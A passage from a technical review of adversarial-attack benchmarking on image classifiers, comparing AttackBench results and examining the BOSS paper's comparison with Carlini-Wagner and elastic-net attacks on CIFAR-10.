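The published CW-L2 code allows up to 90,000 gradients per image, but AttackBench allows only about 1,000. If the search over $c$ keeps its nine steps, each step gets about 110 iterations. AdvLib's CW still reached 96.0% on the undefended network, close to DDN-NQ's 98.0%, so the shorter search did little harm there. On the network with the certified defence, CW scored 58.2% and DDN-NQ 88.7%. A longer run might narrow that gap. In Rony and colleagues' tests, a full CW attack made smaller changes than DDN on an undefended Wide ResNet.

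The benchmark therefore shows which attack is best within 2,000 passes, not with unlimited time. That comparison is reasonable for anyone who has to test many networks, but the choice of limit suits attacks whose default settings fit within it.

**Optimality compares an attack with the best results of the attacks tested.** Suppose a third attack in the made-up example found changes of 0.1 and 0.3 for the first two images. Attack A's optimality would fall from 0.86 to 0.75 and attack B's from 0.93 to 0.81, although neither attack had changed. An optimality near 100% shows that an attack is close to the best known distances, which may still be well above the smallest possible ones. Scionis and colleagues, who include several of AttackBench's authors, add that testing attacks one at a time ignores how well they complement one another. Two attacks with the same average may find small changes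 for different images, and running both would then be better than running either for longer.

Some of the detailed results do not fit the formula. In the L2 tests, Torchattacks' APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes, so it can't have searched for adversarial examples. Its success rate is still 61% on the network with the certified defence and 5.2% on the undefended one. These successes are probably images that each network mislabels even without an attack, which would mean that AttackBench's success rates include such images. Its optimality on the undefended network is 66.2%, although the formula should give about zero. Errors like this one and the one in EAD's row do not affect the leading attacks, but they are a reason to check a low-ranked result before relying on it.

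The score also covers only distance and gives no credit for confidence, so running CW with a positive kappa would lower its optimality.

The score also does not reflect how visible a change is. AttackBench would score two images with the same L1 distance equally, even if one concentrated its change in a few values and the other spread it over many more, as the capped attacks in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* do.

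AttackBench includes no generator-based attacks. Its per-image query limit would suit BOSS but not AdvGAN, which would appear to use no computation because it queries the classifier only during training.

### Which attacks lead now

When Cinà and colleagues released the benchmark, they promised to keep its leaderboard up to date. In August 2025, the AttackBench website still reported the original totals of 20 attacks and 102 implementations. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a 2025 summary of the project, lists DDN, PDPGD, APGD and sigma-zero as the attacks that consistently perform best. Sigma-zero minimises L0, the number of changed values, and has an optimality of 98.4% on CIFAR-10.

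Scionis and colleagues (2026) started from seven kinds of minimum-norm attack, including DDN and sigma-zero but not CW or EAD. One of the seven, APGD-min, was new. It is a version of APGD that adjusts its own distance limit during a single run, shrinking it after a success and enlarging it otherwise, so it does not need a separate search.

They then built a set of attacks for each norm. Their algorithm starts with an empty set. At each step, it either adds an attack or gives more passes to one already in the set, choosing the option that raises average optimality most per additional pass. A set's result for an image is the smallest change that any of its attacks found. The algorithm divided a budget of 12,000 passes per image as follows.

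| Norm | Largest share | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | APGD-min, 9,000 | PDPGD, 2,700 | FMN, 300 |
| L2 | PDGD, 6,100 | ALMA, 3,000 | APGD-min, 2,900 |
| L-infinity | APGD-min, 7,500 | PDPGD, 3,500 | FMN, 1,000 |

FMN (fast minimum-norm) is an older attack that adjusts its limit the same way APGD-min does. PDGD is related to PDPGD but has no shrinkage step. The shares include extra runs from random starting points and runs aimed at particular wrong labels. In L0, sigma-zero received 8,500 of the 12,000 passes.

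DDN received no passes in L2, although it shares first place in AttackBench. This does not mean DDN is weak on its own, because the algorithm leaves out an attack if the others already find changes about as small on the same images. The networks also differ from those in AttackBench, since Scionis and colleagues used 30 defended models and no undefended ones.

In AttackBench's results, the comparison between L2 attacks depends heavily on which networks are tested. ALMA beats DDN-NQ by 98.9% to 98.0% on the undefended network and by 98.4% to 96.6% on the adversarially trained network from 2023. ALMA's average is about 76% because it scores 62.5% on the confidence-calibrated network and 37.6% on the k-winners-take-all network. ALMA may therefore be the better choice for ordinary or adversarially trained networks, while DDN is safer if the defence is unusual.

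Scionis and colleagues tested the sets on 13 models they had not used to build them. With 12,000 passes, the average optimality was 98.9% in L1 and 99.6% in both L2 and L-infinity. With 4,000 passes, it was already 97.8%, 98.8% and 99.3%, respectively. These figures are relative to the researchers' own pool of attacks, so they are not comparable with AttackBench's percentages.

Papers on new attacks do not always report the results needed for such a ranking. *SDM* (2026) compares settings of its fixed-budget attack by success rate on CIFAR-10 after 10 and 20 iterations. Ranking the attack against DDN or PDPGD would require running it with a distance search and recording the smallest change for each image.

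## The BOSS comparison with Carlini-Wagner and elastic-net attacks

AttackBench leaves out generator-based attacks, but Alkhouri and colleagues compared one, BOSS, with CW and EAD on CIFAR-10. BOSS fits a new generator to each image. They ran CW-L2 and CW-L-infinity with kappa at 0 and at 10, EAD, and three versions of BOSS with different image losses. Each test image had nine targets, one for every label except the one the classifier originally gave.

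The best result on each of the six measures came from these attacks:

| Measure | Best result | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | EAD and BOSS |
| Mean L2 | 0.42 | CW-L2, kappa 0 |
| Mean L-infinity | 0.0519 | CW-L2, kappa 0 |
| Mean SSIM | 0.9999 | CW-L-infinity, kappa 10 |
| Mean adversarial confidence | 0.9966 | CW-L-infinity, kappa 10 |
| Mean run time | Under 17 s | CW-L-infinity |

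BOSS ties for the highest success rate but does not lead on any other measure. It is still competitive, because no attack from another family matches or beats it on all six measures. EAD has the same success rate but takes more than six times as long, and CW's success rate is below 100%.

CW-L2 with kappa at 0 makes the smallest changes. With kappa at 10, it has the second-highest confidence, behind CW-L-infinity, which has the largest L2 in the table. EAD has a 100% success rate and makes smaller L2 changes than BOSS. The choice between the families therefore depends on how much extra run time or loss of confidence is acceptable in exchange for smaller changes.

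### The case for BOSS

Alkhouri and colleagues argue for BOSS on the grounds that it succeeded on every attempt, the classifier gave the target label a mean probability of 0.98 to 0.99, and an attack took 17 to 22 seconds. CW-L2 took 96 to 97 seconds and EAD took 142, so BOSS was about four to six times as fast as CW-L2 and six to eight times as fast as EAD.

They acknowledge that some versions of CW and EAD made smaller changes. The difference from CW-L2 is large:

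| Attack | Mean L2 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| CW-L2, kappa 0 | 0.42 | 96 to 97 |
| CW-L2, kappa 10 | 0.78 | 96 to 97 |
| BOSS, three versions | About 1.1 to 1.2 | 17 to 22 |

BOSS's changes are more than two and a half times as large in L2 norm as those of CW-L2 with kappa at 0, and more than twice the usual L2 limit of 0.5. An attacker who only needs a wrong label and an image that still looks right might accept this, but BOSS is unsuitable for measuring how close the decision boundary lies because it would make the network look far more robust than it is.

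The paper also says that CW with kappa at 10 involves a "nearly 50% increase" in the norms, but it does not make clear what the increase is relative to. The L2 is 86% higher than for CW-L2 at a kappa of 0. It is about 30 to 35% lower than for BOSS, so a reader who takes the sentence as a comparison with BOSS would get the order of the two attacks wrong.

### Does BOSS have the highest confidence?

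In the paper's table, both versions of CW with kappa at 10 have a higher mean adversarial confidence (0.9964 and 0.9966) than every version of BOSS. This contradicts the paper's text, which states that all versions of BOSS give the best confidence. The means fall short of certainty by 1 to 2 percentage points for BOSS and by about a third of a point for CW.

Alkhouri and colleagues call CW's confidence at this setting "similar" and add that its success rate is below 100% (95.2% for one version and 96.8% for the other). The results therefore support the narrower claim that BOSS has the highest confidence among the attacks that succeeded every time.

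Even that claim depends on settings, because the user largely decides the confidence of both attacks in advance, through kappa in CW and through the limit on the output's distance from the desired distribution in BOSS. If that distribution gives the target label a probability of 1, a limit of 0.10 on the Jensen-Shannon distance requires the classifier to give the label a probability of about 98%.

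An earlier version of the paper compared BOSS with CW on MNIST, and there the order was reversed:

| Attack | Success rate | Mean SSIM | Mean confidence | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOSS | 100% | 0.868 | 87.5% | 19.2 |
| CW | 100% | 0.838 | 98.2% | 32.0 |

Alkhouri and colleagues explained in that version that a targeted attack can use a loose limit on the output because the target label only has to rank first. Neither the lower confidence on MNIST nor the higher confidence on CIFAR-10 is therefore a fixed property of BOSS.

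### Distance at equal confidence

BOSS's confidence falls between the levels required by kappa values of 0 and 10. On a network with ten classes, a probability of 0.98 to 0.99 corresponds to a logit gap of roughly 4 to 7. The table has no CW result in that range, but it shows CW-L2's mean L2 distortion rising from 0.42 at a kappa of 0 to 0.78 at a kappa of 10. If the rise is linear, as it nearly was in Zhang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the mean L2 would be about 0.56 at a kappa of 4 and 0.67 at a kappa of 7.

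BOSS's changes would then be 1.6 to 2.1 times as long as CW's at similar confidence. This is approximate because a mean probability does not translate exactly into a mean gap. But BOSS also makes larger changes than CW-L2 at a kappa of 10, where CW has the higher confidence, so the finding that BOSS makes larger changes does not depend on the estimate.

CW's failed attempts cannot explain the difference either. The mean of 0.78 covers only successful attempts and probably leaves out some hard ones. But the failed attempts would have needed an average L2 of at least 7.5 to raise the mean over all attempts to 1.1. That is equivalent to changing every value in the image by about 35 brightness steps.

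### Why CW's confidence is lower than its margin implies

A logit gap of 10 guarantees a probability of at least 0.9996 on a ten-class network. CW's averages of 0.9964 and 0.9966 are lower, so some of the images must have had a gap below 10, for which there are several possible explanations.

- The averages may include failed attempts. If the successful images had a probability of 0.9996, the classifier would need to give its chosen label an average of about 0.9 on the failed ones. That is plausible if the researchers recorded the highest probability whatever the label was.
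- The program may have counted an image as a success once it had the target label, without checking the margin. A few weak images would be enough. If 99 images had a probability of 0.9996 and one had 0.68, the average would be 0.9964.
- The researchers may have rounded or converted the images between the attack and the measurement, which could have reduced the gap on some of them.
- Kappa may have applied to something other than the raw logits, for example to logits that the program had rescaled.

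These explanations have different consequences for the success rates. If CW had to reach a gap of 10 to count as successful, some of its failures may be images that received the target label by a smaller margin. BOSS did not have to meet that requirement. CW's lower success rate at a kappa of 10 could then reflect the stricter requirement, and lowering kappa to 5 might remove much of the difference in success rates while keeping CW's confidence close to BOSS's.

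### Are the baselines sound?

The distances suggest that CW-L2 was run properly in the BOSS comparison, which matters because a badly run older attack can make a new one look better. With kappa at 0, Alkhouri and colleagues' mean L2 of 0.42 is 7% above the 0.392 in Chen and colleagues' comparison, and their mean L-infinity of 0.0519 is 18% above 0.044. EAD's norms are also close to those in its original paper. Differences of this size are normal between two copies of a network and two samples of images.

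The effect of raising kappa is also plausible. CW-L2's mean L2 distortion grew by 0.36 when kappa rose from 0 to 10, compared with 0.29 for Zhang and colleagues' attack over the same range.

The results for CW-L-infinity are much harder to believe. With kappa at 0, its mean L-infinity is 0.1188, or about 30 brightness steps. CW-L2, which does not try to keep the largest change small, reached 0.0519 on the same network. Since CW-L2 found adversarial images with a smaller L-infinity on average, an L-infinity attack that works properly should be able to match or beat it on this measure. Chen and colleagues' iterative gradient attack reached 0.018, less than a sixth of 0.1188.

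The implementation may explain why the Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attack is fast but makes large changes to the image in Alkhouri and colleagues' table. The original attack runs in repeated rounds with a falling threshold $\tau$, which *Feature Squeezing* (2017) also describes, but some software used the same name for an attack without this threshold. The 2018 version of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox took a fixed L-infinity limit from the user and minimised only the logit loss within it. Skipping the repeated rounds would make the attack fast, and the changes would be large because the loss doesn't favour changes smaller than the limit.

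The current version of the toolbox does lower $\tau$, by 10% at a time, but by default it allows only ten iterations at each value. Starting from 1, $\tau$ falls to 0.12 after about 20 reductions and to 0.018 after about 38. If ten iterations are too few to find a solution at one of these values, the search ends early and the largest change stays high.

It is uncertain whether either version of the toolbox produced the results. The earlier version of the BOSS paper lists a learning rate of 0.01 and ten binary search steps for CW, both of which are defaults in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. But 0.01 is a common learning rate, and for the CIFAR-10 table the paper says only that the CW and EAD settings come from the attacks' original papers.

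The result for CW-L-infinity with kappa at 10 has a different problem, because it combines the largest L2 in the table, 1.2, with the highest SSIM, 0.9999. In an area of moderate texture, noise with an L2 of 1.2 should give an SSIM of about 0.978, which is also the lowest score in the table, and an SSIM of 0.9999 would correspond to an L2 of only 0.08. Even at the greatest contrast that pixel values allow, noise with an L2 of 1.2 would lower the SSIM to 0.9991.

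A large change can leave SSIM high if it affects very few places, such as a corner of the image, which falls into few of the windows used to compute SSIM. But CW-L-infinity tends to spread its changes widely, so an error in one of the two columns seems more likely than an unusually well-hidden perturbation.

Without CW-L-infinity, the table would have new leaders in run time, confidence and SSIM. BOSS would be the fastest attack. CW-L2 with kappa at 10 would have the highest confidence, at 0.9964, so the objection to BOSS's confidence claim does not depend on the doubtful CW-L-infinity results.

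### The missing fixed-budget attack

Alkhouri and colleagues chose CW and EAD over PGD because, they write, the formulations of CW and EAD accept any differentiable loss, whereas PGD limits the distance between the images to an Lp norm.

This is a reason to prefer CW and EAD for some of BOSS's other uses, but a weak reason to leave PGD out of this table. PGD can maximise any differentiable loss within its distortion limit, including the probability of a chosen label. The table also compares every attack by L2 and L-infinity, so it could easily include an attack that limits one of those norms.

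PGD would probably be harder to beat on the measures where BOSS does well, because it has no kappa setting that stops it from raising the confidence of a misclassification further. With an L2 limit of 1.1, the mean distance for BOSS, PGD might well reach a confidence above 0.99 on an undefended network within a few dozen steps. Without a PGD test, the table cannot show whether fitting a generator has any advantage over taking gradient steps on the pixels at the same L2 distance.

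### What the run times measure

CW-L2's 97 seconds contrast with the 1.8 seconds per image in the batched run on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images described earlier. That is a factor of 54 for nominally the same attack, about ten times the advantage that BOSS has over CW-L2. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | BOSS comparison | Batched CW run |
|---|---|---|
| Type of attack | Targeted, nine labels per image | Untargeted |
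| Images processed together | Not stated | 1,000 |
| Hardware | Not stated | One GTX 1080 Ti |
| Seconds for CW-L2 | 96 to 97 | 1.8 |

Targeting a particular label can take longer, but the number of iterations cannot exceed the maximum the user sets. It is also unclear from the paper whether the time covers one attempt or all nine on an image. If it covers all nine, CW-L2 took about 11 seconds per attempt, still six times as long as in the batched run. BOSS's time would shrink by the same factor, so it would be faster by the same ratio.

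Processing images one at a time is the most obvious explanation for the rest, and the times for CW and EAD fit it. At Chen and colleagues' settings, CW makes 18,000 passes through the classifier, and EAD in one common implementation makes 1.5 times as many. In Alkhouri and colleagues' table, EAD took 1.46 to 1.48 times as long as CW-L2. If the attacks made these numbers of passes, both needed a little over 5 milliseconds per pass, a realistic speed for a single small image. CW-L2 in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox also currently processes one image at a time by default.

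If this is what happened, batching would greatly reduce CW's time. At the speed of the batched run, 9,000 gradients take 450 seconds for 1,000 images, or 0.45 seconds per image. BOSS, at 17 to 22 seconds, would then take about 40 to 50 times as long as CW, although a different network or graphics card could change this ratio considerably.

BOSS could also gain from batches, but less easily. It already uses a batch of 80 images for a single attack, all generated from copies of one random vector. CW could use a batch of that size to attack 80 different photographs, but BOSS would have to store and train 80 separate generators at once to do the same.

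The ratio between two attacks' run times may also change with the hardware. *Secure machine learning against adversarial samples at test time* measured how fast CW produced images on an ordinary processor and on two models of graphics card. CW was much slower on the processor, while the basic iterative method, another name for the iterative gradient sign attack, was faster on it. In the earlier version of the BOSS paper, CW took only 1.7 times as long as BOSS on MNIST.

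BOSS also stops at the first acceptable image, whereas CW-L2 may have spent much of its 97 seconds reducing an L2 that was already low enough for BOSS to stop. A fairer measure of speed would be the time each attack needs to find an image with the target label at a probability of 0.98 and an L2 below 1.2. CW might reach that point early in its search, especially with a larger initial $c$.

### How many images the table covers

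Alkhouri and colleagues do not state how many CIFAR-10 images they attacked, but the success rates narrow the possibilities. One rate is 95.2381%, or 20/21, so the number of attempts must be a multiple of 21. With nine attempts per image, it must also be a multiple of 9. The smallest such number is 63, which would be seven images with 60 successes.

The 96.82% fits 61 successes out of 63. A third success rate in the table, 99.55%, does not fit, because a single failure in 63 attempts would already lower the rate to 98.4%. If all the attacks faced the same images, the smallest sample that agrees with all three rates is 441 attempts, or 49 images:

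| Reported success rate | Successes out of 63 | Successes out of 441 |
|---|---|---|
| 95.2381% | 60 | 420 |
| 96.82% | 61 | 427 |
| 99.55% | No match | 439 |

Larger multiples, such as 882 attempts on 98 images, would also fit, and the attacks may have run on samples of different sizes. The figure of 49 images is therefore inferred, not reported.

If the 441 attempts were independent, the 95% interval for a success rate of 95.2% would run from 92.8% to 96.9%. They are not independent, because each image is used in nine attempts and an image that resists one target may resist others. The 21 failures could come from as few as three images, and BOSS succeeding where CW fails on only three images would not be enough to show that BOSS is more reliable. If the failures were spread over 21 images, the evidence would be strong. The paper would need to report how many images had at least one failure.

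The distances and run times are less sensitive to the sample. A sample of 49 images could easily establish the difference between a mean L2 of 1.1 and one of 0.42, unless the values vary enormously between images. Small differences between the three versions of BOSS are harder to judge, especially since the table gives no standard deviations.

The image sample is probably so small because the attacks are slow. At 97 seconds per attempt, CW-L2 would take about 12 hours for 441 attempts and ten days for all nine targets on 1,000 images. Giving each of 1,000 images one random target would take 27 hours. This would be a better use of time than trying nine targets on a few dozen images, because it covers many more independent cases.

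### What a repeat should hold fixed

Alkhouri and colleagues presented BOSS at a conference in August 2022, and a footnote in the paper links to their code. The sample size and the CW implementation are the first details to look for in the code. Anyone rerunning the comparison would also need to settle several things that the published table doesn't specify.

Researchers should run every attack on the same network, with the same correctly classified images and the same targets. They should publish the network's weights, since even a second network with the same architecture can shift the mean distance by several per cent. They should also test every finished image for success in the same way, by rounding it to whole brightness levels and checking its label before measuring the distance and the probability.

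Every attack needs to meet the same confidence requirement, such as a probability of at least 0.99 for the target label. On ten classes, a kappa of 6.8 guarantees this for CW and EAD. BOSS would need a correspondingly strict limit on its output, and PGD could search for the smallest distance at which it meets the requirement. Any attempt that misses 0.99 would count as a failure. The researchers could then compare median distances, counting failures as infinite, without deciding how much distance a higher confidence is worth.

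Run-time tests should use the same graphics card for every attack. One test should process a single image at a time, and a second should use the largest batch that fits in memory for each attack, because CW and BOSS differ in how many images they can process together. Recording the best distance found after 1, 10 and 100 seconds would show whether BOSS finds an acceptable image sooner or only stops sooner. Counting passes through the classifier would also be useful, but the generator's computation in BOSS should be listed separately because the pass count omits it.
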